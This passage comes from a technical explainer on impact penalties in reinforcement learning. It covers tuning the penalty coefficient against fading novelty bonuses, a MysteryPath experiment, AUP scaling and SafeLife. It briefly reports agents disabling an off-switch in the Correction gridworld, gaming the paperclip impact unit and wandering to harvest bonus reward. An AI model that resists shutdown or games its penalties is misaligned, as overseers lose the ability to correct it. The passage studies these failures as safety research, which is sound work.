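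Another option is to reward the agent for learning about the penalty. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a robot extra reward when its prediction of the impact penalty is wrong, partly to offset some of the penalty and encourage contact with objects. The robot receives this reward only when the penalty is nonzero, so it still has to make contact at least once by some other means.

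### When the designer lowers the coefficient

A designer who sees an agent freeze will probably lower λ. If an untrained impact model caused the freeze, the lower λ can leave the penalty too small once the agent has learned its surroundings.

Suppose a designer starts with λ = 2. The untrained model gives every move an impact score of 1, so the agent does nothing. The designer lowers λ until the agent starts to move, at 0.8. As the agent explores, the model learns that the door's impact is only 0.1. The agent then finds the task reward and a shortcut through the vase that earns 0.9 more than the way round. With λ = 0.8, the shortcut is still worth an extra 0.1 per episode after the penalty, even when the novelty bonus for breaking the vase has faded to zero.

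With λ = 2, the agent would always have gone round. The shortcut would have been worth −0.1 the first time, with the full novelty bonus, and about −1.1 in the long run. A coefficient of 2 would no longer freeze the agent, because its model now has the right score for the door. The designer adjusted the coefficient to compensate for a temporary error in the model and kept that setting after the error was gone.

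This damage is worse than in the earlier cases because the task reward for the shortcut does not fade, so the agent breaks the vase in every episode. Breaking the vase for novelty becomes less rewarding each time, so the agent eventually stops unless new vases keep earning the full bonus.

Lowering the coefficient can fail even when the impact model is correct. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a designer could make a million small reductions while the system still does nothing, then skip the safe range with the next one. In the door-and-vase example, if the agent needs 81 openings to find the task reward, the coefficient must be between 1 and 1.11. A designer who starts at 12 and goes down in steps of 0.3 will reach 1.2, which stops the agent after 69 openings, and then 0.9, at which the agent breaks the vase on the 28th choice.

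Smaller steps would help in this example, but Armstrong and Levinstein's main concern is that there may be no safe range. A powerful system might change the future a great deal just by acting, for instance through news reports and economic policy. Any useful action would then have a large impact, so H/h would be close to 1, and the designer would need a better impact measure instead of a better coefficient.

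Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice when the coefficient has become too low, because the agent may be able to foresee some long-term effects of its actions that the people watching it cannot.

Greater competence can also freeze the agent. Lindner and colleagues argue that in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, an agent that predicts those consequences in detail has more reason to do nothing, since every action then differs greatly from inaction. If better predictions raised the door's impact score from 0.1 to 0.5, the workable range would close on the fourth opening instead of the hundredth. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will need a higher coefficient as it improves, because learning may either lower the scores of harmless acts, as with the untrained model, or raise them.

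### What the example leaves out

The agent in the example looks only one step ahead, but most agents also count later rewards, discounted for delay. Suppose an agent has learned that a task reward of 5 lies 50 steps beyond the door. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth about 3 units at the door, so the agent opens it at any λ below about 30, with or without a bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth less than 0.03, and even a λ of 1.2 stops the agent once the bonus has gone. The best penalty coefficient can therefore depend on the discount factor. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* varied both in SafeLife, a test environment for side effects built on Conway's Game of Life.

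Many agents also take some actions at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the simplest method, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. With three actions and ε = 0.1, an agent frozen by an untrained impact model would open the door at random about once in 30 choices, which would correct the model and end the freeze. But the agent is just as likely to break the vase, and would do so about 33 times over 1,000 choices. No penalty coefficient prevents this, because random actions don't depend on the reward.

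The example also assumes that the agent knows each act's current value, but in practice it relies on learned values, which lag behind a fading bonus. Morere and Ramos argue that the task becomes harder to learn because the agent is estimating a quantity that keeps changing. *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an extreme result in which the agent goes to the most novel state it knows and stays there for the whole episode, even though the bonus there is already shrinking.

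In the example, the lag would postpone the damage. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the agent correctly values the vase at 0.20. Its estimate for the door starts at the true first value, 0.92, and moves a tenth of the way toward the latest net reward after each opening. The estimate takes 29 openings to fall below 0.20, so the agent breaks the vase on the 30th choice instead of the 13th. If the agent had no estimate for the vase, it might never break the vase on purpose.

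The example is too simplified for its exact numbers to predict how a real agent will behave. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added bonuses to agents that a small penalty had frozen, a bonus of only 0.3 times the penalty got them exploring again, although by one-step arithmetic the bonus would have to be larger than the penalty.

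## What happens when a trained agent is charged for exploring?

In an experiment published in August 2026, Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents with and without a penalty on exploratory moves, and with and without a novelty bonus. A penalty of less than a hundredth of the task reward stopped every agent trained with it from looking for its goal.

Their main environment, MysteryPath, comes from a set of memory tests that Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023) describe in *Memory Gym*. The agent starts at the edge of a grid and must follow an invisible path to a goal on the opposite side. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. In the version that *AGaLiTe* (2023) describes, the grid is 7 by 7, an episode lasts at most 128 steps and a red cross appears after a fall. The path stays the same within an episode but changes in the next, so the agent has to find it by trial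 and error and remember which steps failed.

Reaching the goal earns 1. In the penalty version, each step off the path subtracts 1/128, so even an agent that fell at every step would lose only 1. Malegaonkar and colleagues state that this leaves the best policy unchanged, because falls are avoidable. But only an agent that already knows the path can avoid them all. An agent that has to find it will usually fall a few times. Seven falls would lose it only 0.055, so searching for the goal is still far better than giving up.

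They compared six neural network architectures. Five have a memory: the older GRU and LSTM, and the newer RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2. The sixth has no memory and serves as a control. They trained every combination of architecture, reward and bonus ten times, using a different random seed and 20 million steps each time. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the tests.

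### The two bonuses

The first bonus is E3B, which Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*. A network turns each observation into a list of numbers, φ. It learns to do this by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations, so it tends to keep what the agent can control and drop the rest. The bonus is

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ

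where C is the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier observations in the episode, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The bonus is large when φ is unlike those earlier observations. If every state had a completely separate description, the bonus would be about 1/n for a state the agent had already visited n times in that episode. C resets when a new episode starts, so E3B is an episodic bonus.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *NovelD* (2021), reward the agent for crossing from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. Their bonus is

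max(novelty of the new state − α × novelty of the old state, 0)

and the agent receives it only on its first visit to a state in each episode. Novelty here is the prediction error from random network distillation. With α = 0.5, the value that worked best in their tests, a step from a state with a novelty of 0.2 to one with a novelty of 0.8 earns 0.7, and the step back earns nothing. Unlike E3B, NovelD fades over training. When Henaff and colleagues multiplied the two bonuses together, E3B was the larger part for most of training.

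Malegaonkar and colleagues divided each bonus by a running standard deviation, which may have undone some of NovelD's fading. They then multiplied the result by a bonus coefficient β of 0.03.

### What the penalty did

Without a bonus, the penalty reduced the success rate of every architecture to zero.

| Architecture | No penalty, no bonus | No penalty, E3B | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
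|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With either bonus, adding the penalty made little difference to how well the agents did. Their performance depended on their memory. A bonus leads an agent to test more cells, but an agent that forgets the results will keep falling in the same places. With E3B and the penalty, GRU fell 14 times per episode and GatedDeltaNet fell 7 times.

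Over the last 80% of training, the agents without a bonus kept moving largely at random, but only among cells they knew to be safe. Their median number of falls was zero, and their episodes ran to the 128-step limit. Designers often look for stalled learning by checking whether a policy has become too predictable, and that check would have missed this failure to explore.

A small reward for staying in familiar places did almost as much harm. In another version, the agent had no penalty but earned 0.1/128, a tenth of the penalty for a fall, each time it returned to a cell it had already visited. Without a bonus, the success rates of the five memory architectures dropped to between 0.02 and 0.07. The E3B bonus again brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back up, to 0.55 and 0.62. The agents seem to stop searching when exploring earns slightly less per step than staying on known ground, whether the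 designer penalizes exploring or rewards staying.

### How a bonus smaller than the penalty ended the freeze

The E3B bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step, so it makes sense that it got the agents moving. The NovelD bonus averaged only 0.3 times the penalty, yet GatedDeltaNet did equally well with both. If agents simply compared each step's bonus with its penalty, the NovelD bonus should have been too small to get them moving.

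Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus works by keeping agents exploring until they find the reward for reaching the goal, not by outweighing the penalty. In their view, frozen agents fail because they never see that reward and so have nothing to learn from.

The bonus could still outweigh the penalty, because the figure of 0.3 is an average over all steps, whereas the penalty applies only to falls. GatedDeltaNet with NovelD fell 6.7 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.052. Its average bonus was about 0.0023 per step, or 0.29 over a full 128-step episode, more than five times that penalty. Episodes that end at the goal are shorter, but at this rate the bonus exceeds the penalty in any episode longer than 23 steps.

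NovelD also gives most of its bonus on first visits. An average bonus of 0.3 times the penalty over 128 steps adds up to about 38 full penalties. If fewer than 38 steps in a full episode earned the bonus, the average bonus on those steps was larger than the penalty for a fall. A fall may also earn a bonus, since the red cross makes a new image. Malegaonkar and colleagues report only the average, so their data don't show whether the bonus outweighed the penalty on the steps where it mattered.

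Their other evidence is a list of when agents first reached the goal. The agent never reached it in the six listed runs without a bonus, but did so within the first 9,376 steps in all twelve runs with one. However, the training program collects 8,192 steps (512 from each of 16 copies of the environment) before it first changes the policy, and eleven of the twelve first successes came earlier than that. A bonus affects behavior only through changes to the policy, so those eleven successes were luck. Untrained agents without a bonus should have been about as lucky. It is unclear why none of them was, though perhaps the two groups' figures come from different kinds of episodes. The list is therefore weak evidence that frozen agents never saw the reward, although the record of falls and episode lengths shows that they had stopped searching.

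There is still good reason to think that an agent needs a bonus only for a while. The reward for one success equals the penalty for 128 falls, so an agent that falls seven times per episode breaks even, ignoring discounting, once it reaches the goal in about 5.5% of episodes. GatedDeltaNet reached it in 17% with no bonus and no penalty. An agent at this level could probably keep going without a bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues kept β constant throughout, but they could have tested this by switching the bonus off partway through training, which would also have shown what happens when a bonus fades.

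### Why a second maze caused no freeze

In MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near its starting point, walks down a corridor to a junction and has to choose the matching object. Malegaonkar and colleagues set the penalty at 1/845 per move because episodes are limited to 845 steps. The penalty caused no collapse. Without a bonus, GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but both varied so much between runs that these drops may be due to chance.

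According to the main text, the two mazes differ because MemoryS13 has no state where an agent can wait without a penalty. The paper's appendix contradicts this. It describes a "done" action that carries no penalty in MemoryS13 and calls it a "zero-cost sanctuary". An agent could repeat that action for a whole episode and never be penalized.

A more likely reason is that the task reward in MemoryS13 is easy to find. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses earns 0.5 on average, while the total penalty for a 30-move walk is less than 0.04. In MysteryPath, an untrained agent will probably fall many times before it reaches the goal once. To test this explanation, one could penalize waiting in MysteryPath or, separately, make its goal easier to reach by chance, and see which change prevents the freeze. Removing the unpenalized action from MemoryS13 would not test it, because the agents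 there did not freeze.

### A larger bonus coefficient

Although a bonus cured the freeze, a larger one did worse in a small test. Malegaonkar and colleagues raised β from 0.03 to 0.1 with E3B, using the two architectures that had gained most from the bonus. Both dropped to zero success after 5 million steps, compared with about 0.22 at the same point with β = 0.03. They ran only one seed for each architecture, in the version of MysteryPath without a penalty.

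The size of the bonus may be the cause. With β = 0.03, E3B adds about 0.02 per step, or 2.6 over a full episode, which already exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the bonus grew in proportion to β, it would total almost 9 over a full episode. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent with such a large bonus may get more reward by wandering until time runs out. Its success rate would be zero, as in the freeze, but it would be exploring constantly.

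Even a β of 0.03 was too high when the task reward already guided the agent. In a version of the task that gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, E3B lowered the average success rate of the memory architectures from 0.486 to 0.386, while the smaller NovelD bonus raised it from 0.486 to 0.512.

In the penalty version, Malegaonkar and colleagues tested only one value of β and one penalty size. Their results establish that a small penalty can freeze an agent and that a bonus can prevent this, but not how wide the range of workable coefficients is.

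### An exploration penalty is not an impact penalty

MysteryPath penalizes the agent for stepping in the wrong place, but the resulting fall changes only the agent's position. Relative reachability would score the fall at about zero, because the agent can still reach every cell it could reach before. Nothing in the maze can break, so an agent with too large a novelty bonus wastes time but does no damage.

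The study also says little about fading. E3B starts again in every episode, and Malegaonkar and colleagues leave purely lifelong bonuses to future work.

An older test called Deep Sea, part of *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has a similar trap and the same limits. The agent moves down a grid of N rows, going left or right at each step. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and the agent reaches a treasure with a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out that moving left looks best everywhere until the agent has found the treasure. In a variant of this test, *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) found that on larger grids a learner without added exploration settled on always taking the same action.

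Deep Sea is weaker evidence about penalties, because the treasure is hard to find even when moving right carries no penalty. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) gives the chance of finding it with random moves as (1/2)^N for a grid of N rows, or about one in a million for 20 rows. In MysteryPath, Malegaonkar and colleagues trained the same agents with and without the penalty, so they could attribute the freeze to the penalty.

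No published experiment appears to combine a fading novelty bonus with a true impact penalty. The closest is probably the 2019 work on gentle object manipulation, in which a robot earned extra reward for wrongly predicting its own penalty, but that penalty was for forceful contact rather than lasting change. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner et al., 2019) uses a true impact penalty but weighs it only against a task reward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also penalizes moves that are hard to reverse, without weighing a novelty bonus against the penalty.

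Researchers who combine exploration with safety often use a constraint instead of a penalty. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) maximizes an exploration bonus subject to a required level of safety. In *ActSafe* (2024), the agent seeks out whatever its model is most uncertain about, but chooses only among policies it has reason to consider safe. Such a constraint holds no matter how large the bonus is, so these experiments cannot show how a penalty coefficient should change as a bonus fades.

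## How should the penalty be scaled?

Malegaonkar and colleagues' penalty was easy to interpret because each fall lost the agent 1/128 of the reward for reaching the goal. An impact penalty is harder to interpret because, as Lindner and colleagues note, its coefficient λ usually has to convert units of impact into units of reward. The impact score depends on the number of states, the auxiliary goals and the discount factor, so a coefficient of 3 may be far too low in one environment and far too high in another. Dividing the score by a quantity that varies in the same way removes part of this dependence, but the designer still has to balance the scaled penalty against a novelty bonus that shrinks during training.

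### What the raw numbers depend on

Krakovna and colleagues define relative reachability as

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

As before, s is the agent's new state, s′ is the baseline, and R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it cannot. The sum runs over all |S| states. The formula counts only losses in reachability, replacing any gain with 0.

Suppose an environment has 50 squares, five of them on a ledge. An agent that jumps down cannot climb back up, so it loses 5 states out of 50 and the score is 0.10. If the same ledge were in an environment of 500 squares, the score would be 0.01, and the designer would need ten times the coefficient to discourage the same jump.

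The penalty for breaking something also depends on what the agent has already broken. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four states, one for each combination of whole and broken. Breaking the first vase makes half the states unreachable, so it scores 1/2. Under the stepwise baseline, breaking the second makes only one more state unreachable and scores 1/4. In a room with ten vases, breaking the last would score 1/1,024. A coefficient that protects the first vase may therefore do little to protect the others after one accident.

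Discounting changes the scores again. With a discount factor γ, a state k steps away has a reachability of γ^k instead of 1, and the first vase scores (1 + γ)/4. The discounted measure also penalizes some harmless moves, such as walking away from a square, because the agent would then take longer to return to it.

AUP compares values instead of reachability. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The raw penalty adds up the changes across all the goals, compared with a no-op:

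PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The raw penalty can vary widely with the number of goals and the discount factor γ. A goal that gives a reward of up to 1 per step is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 with γ = 0.9 and 250 with γ = 0.996. An action that left the agent unable to achieve any of its goals could therefore have a raw penalty of 50 with five goals and γ = 0.9, or 7,500 with thirty goals and γ = 0.996.

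### Dividing by what the agent could achieve

Turner and colleagues therefore divide the raw penalty by the total value of the auxiliary goals after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 to the agent after a no-op, and 10, 2 and 4 after it breaks a vase. The raw penalty is 4, and dividing it by the no-op total of 20 gives a scaled penalty of 0.20. With thirty goals in the same pattern, the raw penalty would be 40 and the total 200, which again gives 0.20. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten also leaves the scaled penalty unchanged.

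Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes the scaled penalty. If the designer added 1 to every auxiliary reward at every step in an environment that never ends, the agent's preferences between actions would stay the same, but with γ = 0.996, each of the three goals would be worth 250 more. The raw penalty would still be 4 and the total would rise to 770, so the scaled penalty would drop from 0.20 to about 0.005.

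The discount factor does not cancel out completely. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward only in one square, a step toward that square gets the agent there one step sooner than a no-op would, which raises the value of the goal by a fraction (1 − γ)/γ. This fraction is about 0.004 with γ = 0.996 and 0.11 with γ = 0.9. With λ = 0.67, the total penalty for ten such steps is 0.03 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, even though the agent has only moved.

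Turner and colleagues prove that a designer who multiplies the task reward by a positive number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the best policy unchanged. A λ of 0.67 for a goal worth 1 therefore corresponds to a λ of 33.5 for a goal worth 50.

### One coefficient in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the scaled penalty in five small gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. In four of the gridworlds it earned 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth it earned 1 for rescuing a vase. The researchers also kept a score, hidden from the agent, and subtracted 2 from it if the agent caused the side effect being tested. An agent that finished the task without the side effect scored 1, one that finished with it scored −1, and one that did nothing scored 0.

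For each trial they drew 30 random auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a reward between 0 and 1. These goals contained no information about crates, people or vases. By default, λ was 0.67 and γ was 0.996 in all five gridworlds.

| Gridworld | Side effect | No penalty | Learned AUP | AUP with planning | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
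| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The learned version of AUP learned by trial and error, while the planning version had a perfect model of the environment and looked nine steps ahead. The relative-reachability agent also planned, with a λ of 0.2. It used the inaction baseline, which explains its failure in Offset. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses.

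The same λ worked in very different situations, which is good evidence that the scaled penalty means roughly the same thing across gridworlds. But all five environments were tiny and gave a reward of exactly 1 for the task, so λ was never tested with a different reward.

The experiments also could not show whether the penalty would stop an agent from exploring. Whatever the penalty, the learning agent acted entirely at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes, and took a random action a fifth of the time after that. So it could find the goal and learn the auxiliary values without a novelty bonus, and without ever choosing to accept a penalty. Random movement can also push crates and bump into people, but the results in the table come from the final policy. Turner and colleagues say they are concerned only with that policy, and that AUP should be compatible with methods for avoiding damage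 during training.

The learned penalty and scale provably settle on the correct values in the long run if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A frozen agent no longer does this, so the proof doesn't cover it.

When Turner and colleagues varied the settings for the learned version, five random goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used only one in the much larger SafeLife. In Options, a discount factor of about 0.996 worked best. Lower factors penalized moving heavily, as in the walking example, and with factors closer to 1 the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. Small values of λ let the agent push the crate into the corner. When λ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal.

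### Why a coefficient above 1 stops the agent

Reaching the goal ends the episode, and afterwards the agent cannot earn anything for any auxiliary goal. Every Qᵢ for that final move is therefore 0. The raw penalty is the sum of |0 − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, which is the same as SCALE, so the scaled penalty is exactly 1. The agent's reward for the move is

1 − λ · 1 = 1 − λ

The goal is worth 0.33 when λ = 0.67 but −0.2 when λ = 1.2, so at the higher λ the agent does better by standing still and earning 0.

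λ has to be below 1 whatever the random goals, grid size or discount factor. The main practical benefit of the scaling is that the designer knows this limit before training. With the raw penalty, the limit would be 1/SCALE, which could be 1/50 in one environment and 1/7,500 in another.

The true limit is somewhat lower, since the agent also has to walk to the goal. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67, each step in the walking example has a penalty of about 0.07, so the 0.33 at the end outweighs only four steps. An agent more than five moves from the goal would stay put. The limit also applies only where finishing the task ends the episode. Offset has no goal square, so an agent with λ = 1.2 might still rescue the vase there.

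Finishing the task also incurs a larger penalty than many kinds of damage. It removes all of the agent's prospects on the auxiliary goals and so scores 1, while an action that removes 30% of them scores 0.3. The agent still prefers finishing the task to doing the damage because finishing earns a task reward.

Scaling cannot fix the failure in Correction, where the episode ends unless the agent disables its off-switch within two steps. Turner and colleagues explain the failure with an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), and waiting one step before disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is only 1. After scaling, this difference is (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.004, the same score as a single step in the walking example.

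A penalty this small cannot deter the agent when λ is below 1. The learned version left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and then it had no reason to reach the goal. Doing nothing is the best outcome in this gridworld, so a paralyzed agent gets the top score. The planning version solved the problem by comparing the two options after several steps of inaction. By then, an agent that had left the switch alone would have been shut off, so the two options differed greatly.

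### Picking the best of eight coefficients

Krakovna and colleagues compared 24 combinations of baseline, deviation measure and related choices. For each combination in each gridworld, they tried penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and reported the results for whichever did best in the last 100 episodes. They did not try to find a scale that would carry over between environments.

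The wide range of coefficients made sense because the scores were hard to predict. Reaching the goal usually earned 50, and relative reachability is never above 1. A coefficient of 0.1 could reduce the reward for an action by at most 0.1, which is less than the reward lost on each move in the gridworld with the box. With a coefficient of 300, the penalty for a single action could exceed the whole task reward if the action scored above 0.17.

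The search used the best of eight coefficients for each penalty, so a failure is strong evidence against the penalty's underlying measure: none of the other seven would have done better. In the box gridworld, the agent could push a box into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. The simpler unreachability measure gave both pushes the maximum score of 1, and the agent chose the corner even with the best coefficient.

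The successes are harder to interpret, because a measure that worked at only one of the eight coefficients would look as good in the results as one that worked at all of them. Neighboring coefficients also differed by a factor of about three, so a search like this can miss a narrower workable range. Naiff and Goel warn that the workable range may be hard to find, and a designer cannot tell from the published scores how serious this problem is.

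Scoring only the last 100 of 10,000 episodes also leaves out damage done during training. An agent could break a vase in each of the first 9,900 episodes and still get a perfect score. This scoring is reasonable for comparing final policies in a simulation, but it would be a poor way to choose λ for a robot that learns in a real room.

The search also relied on information a designer would not normally have. Krakovna and colleagues chose λ using a hidden performance score that accounts for everything the designer cares about, including side effects. If a designer could write that score down, the agent could learn from it directly and would not need an impact penalty. Turner and colleagues also used a hidden score, but they used the same default λ in every test, so their result depends less on fitting λ to each one.

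### Measuring impact in paperclips

Turner had earlier proposed a more concrete way to scale the penalty in the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, published online under the name TurnTrout. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. At every step, the agent estimates the impact of sending the signal, and this estimate is the *impact unit*. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units, and the agent divides every penalty by N times the unit. A larger budget has the same effect as a smaller λ.

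In the door-and-vase example, suppose making a paperclip has an impact of 0.02. Taking this as one unit, opening the door, with an impact of 0.1, uses 5 units, and breaking the vase uses 50. With a budget of 20 units, the scaled penalties are 0.25 and 2.5. In Turner's proposal, the agent's task utility always lies between 0 and 1, so no action with a scaled penalty above 1 can be worth taking. The agent therefore won't break the vase, however much that would help with the task.

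Dividing by the impact of making a paperclip avoids one weakness of dividing by total value. That impact is a difference between two values, so a constant added to the auxiliary rewards cancels out. Turner and colleagues kept the idea as an option in the 2019 paper, which lets the designer divide by the penalty for "some mild action". They prove that, with this scaling, multiplying the auxiliary rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change the best policy's reward.

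An agent could cheat by making the unit larger. To prevent this, Turner proposed a penalty of 1.01, just above the highest possible utility, for any action that the agent expects to raise the unit. In case a reference action has an unusually large impact, the agent could also take the smallest nonzero impact among 50 similar actions, and then use the smallest unit it has ever calculated. If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets the 1.01 penalty, so the agent does nothing.

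These safeguards suit an agent that plans with a good model of the world, which is what Turner had in mind. They could easily freeze an agent that has to learn its auxiliary values. If those values all start at zero, the unit is zero too, so the agent never acts and never learns better values. A single bad estimate could also inflate the penalty permanently. If the agent once estimated the impact of a paperclip at 0.0002 instead of 0.02, it would keep that figure under the rule of using the smallest unit. Opening the door would then use 500 units instead of 5, for a scaled penalty of 25.

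A novelty bonus weakens the protection. If the bonus can be as high as 1, the total reward for a new state can be as high as 2. An action with a scaled penalty of 1.5 may then be worth taking the first time, and the penalty of 1.01 may no longer deter the agent from raising its unit. A designer who adds a bonus would have to raise the fixed penalty and lower N to restore the guarantee.

A reader of the post doubted that such an agent could do anything useful, because people might be used to the paperclip device but slightly more likely to switch the agent off after any other action. Being switched off affects nearly every auxiliary goal, so all those other actions would have a large impact compared with the unit. A well-chosen unit does not help if the impact of harmless actions is too high. Turner suggested starting with a small N and raising it until the agent is useful. A 2019 follow-up,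 *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, reports some experimental support for this approach.

### Ways of thinking about the coefficient

Even with a good scale, the designer has to choose a value for λ. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how much the designer suspects the task reward is wrong. Lindner and colleagues compare the setup to Bayesian statistics, with the penalty representing what the designer knew beforehand and λ controlling how far the result may move from it. Both ideas help explain why someone might want a larger or smaller λ, but neither gives a value.

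Lindner and colleagues also describe λ as a *Lagrange multiplier*. A designer might want the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its impact below some level. The matching λ is the value at which an agent that is penalized for its impact, but given no explicit limit, chooses the same policy as an agent that obeys the limit.

This view makes it clearer why a fading bonus is a problem. The shortcut through the vase earns 0.9 more than the way round, and breaking the vase has an impact of 1. To enforce a limit that rules out breaking it, λ has to be above 0.9. If the first breakage also earns a novelty bonus of 1, λ has to be above 1.9. As the bonus fades, this threshold falls from 1.9 to 0.9, even though the limit stays the same.

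Turner (2022, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*) suggests lowering AUP's penalty weight, λ, until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues share Armstrong and Levinstein's concern that lowering λ in steps can skip the safe range, and say other common ways of tuning λ have the same weakness.

Some of their proposals would make the choice of λ matter less. In one, the agent treats a high impact score as a reason to ask its designer for feedback, particularly when the task reward and the penalty conflict. The designer would still have to choose the score that triggers a question, so the scale of the measure would still matter, but a badly chosen threshold would lead to too many or too few questions before it led to damage.

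Lindner and colleagues also discuss an idea of Armstrong and Levinstein's for environments where small actions have unpredictable effects. The measure would compare the probabilities of different outcomes, averaged over all disturbances unrelated to the agent, rather than compare the agent's future with one particular future in which it did nothing. If moving around changes tomorrow's weather but not the chance of rain, it would have no measured impact on the weather. This would lower the scores of harmless actions relative to harmful ones and so widen the range of workable coefficients, which dividing both scores by the same number cannot do. Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that used the idea.

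### A scaled penalty and a fading bonus

Suppose a designer adds a count-based novelty bonus with β = 0.5 to the AUP reward and sets λ to 1.2. The agent looks only one step ahead and is standing next to the goal. If it has already reached the goal n times, the next visit is worth

1 − 1.2 + 0.5/√(n+1) = 0.5/√(n+1) − 0.2

The first visit is worth 0.30, the sixth 0.004 and the seventh −0.011. The agent reaches the goal six times and then stops.

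| λ | Times the agent reaches the goal |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No limit |
| 1.05 | 99 |
| 1.1 | 24 |
| 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.4 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0 |

In the door-and-vase example, the agent froze because it had not found a task reward. Here it freezes even though it has collected the full task reward every time, because that reward alone never outweighed the penalty. A designer who watched 50 successful episodes with λ = 1.05 would have no reason to expect the agent to stop after episode 99. A designer who knows the limit of 1 can easily avoid this mistake.

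Keeping λ below 1 can leave too little protection while the bonus is large. Suppose pushing the crate into the corner has a scaled penalty of 0.3 and earns no task reward. With β = 0.5, λ must be above 1.67 to stop the agent from pushing the crate once out of curiosity, but with λ that high the agent won't keep reaching the goal. With β = 0.15, any λ between 0.5 and 1 will, from the start, prevent the push and still keep the goal worthwhile after the bonus has faded.

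In the door-and-vase example, changing β could not widen the range of workable coefficients, because the bonus was the agent's only reward. A smaller β does help once the agent also has a task reward that does not fade. When the goal is worth 1 and reaching it has a scaled penalty of 1, β must be smaller than the scaled penalty for the mildest side effect the designer wants to prevent. A β of 0.15 may still be enough for exploration, since a harmless step has a penalty of only about 0.003 with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67.

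To use this rule, the designer has to know the scores of side effects before training, but designers usually add an impact penalty because nobody can list the side effects. The agent also has to know the scores. While its estimates are still close to zero, even a bonus of 0.15 makes it push the crate. Rescaling the bonus can undo the protection later in training, as it did for the vase.

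## Do gridworld results hold in a larger environment?

Gridworlds are small, which makes them convenient but also weak evidence about larger environments. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a larger test environment in *SafeLife 1.0*, partly because they worried that safety methods tuned on small, hand-made levels might work only on those levels. Several groups have since trained penalized agents in SafeLife. High penalty coefficients freeze agents there too, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) can still reduce damage, but the numerical settings from the gridworlds did not carry over.

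### How SafeLife differs from the gridworlds

SafeLife is a game played on a grid of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors (out of eight) comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and all other cells stay as they are. Some patterns stay still, some oscillate, and some grow chaotically. Removing one cell from a stable pattern can make the rest collapse or spread many steps later.

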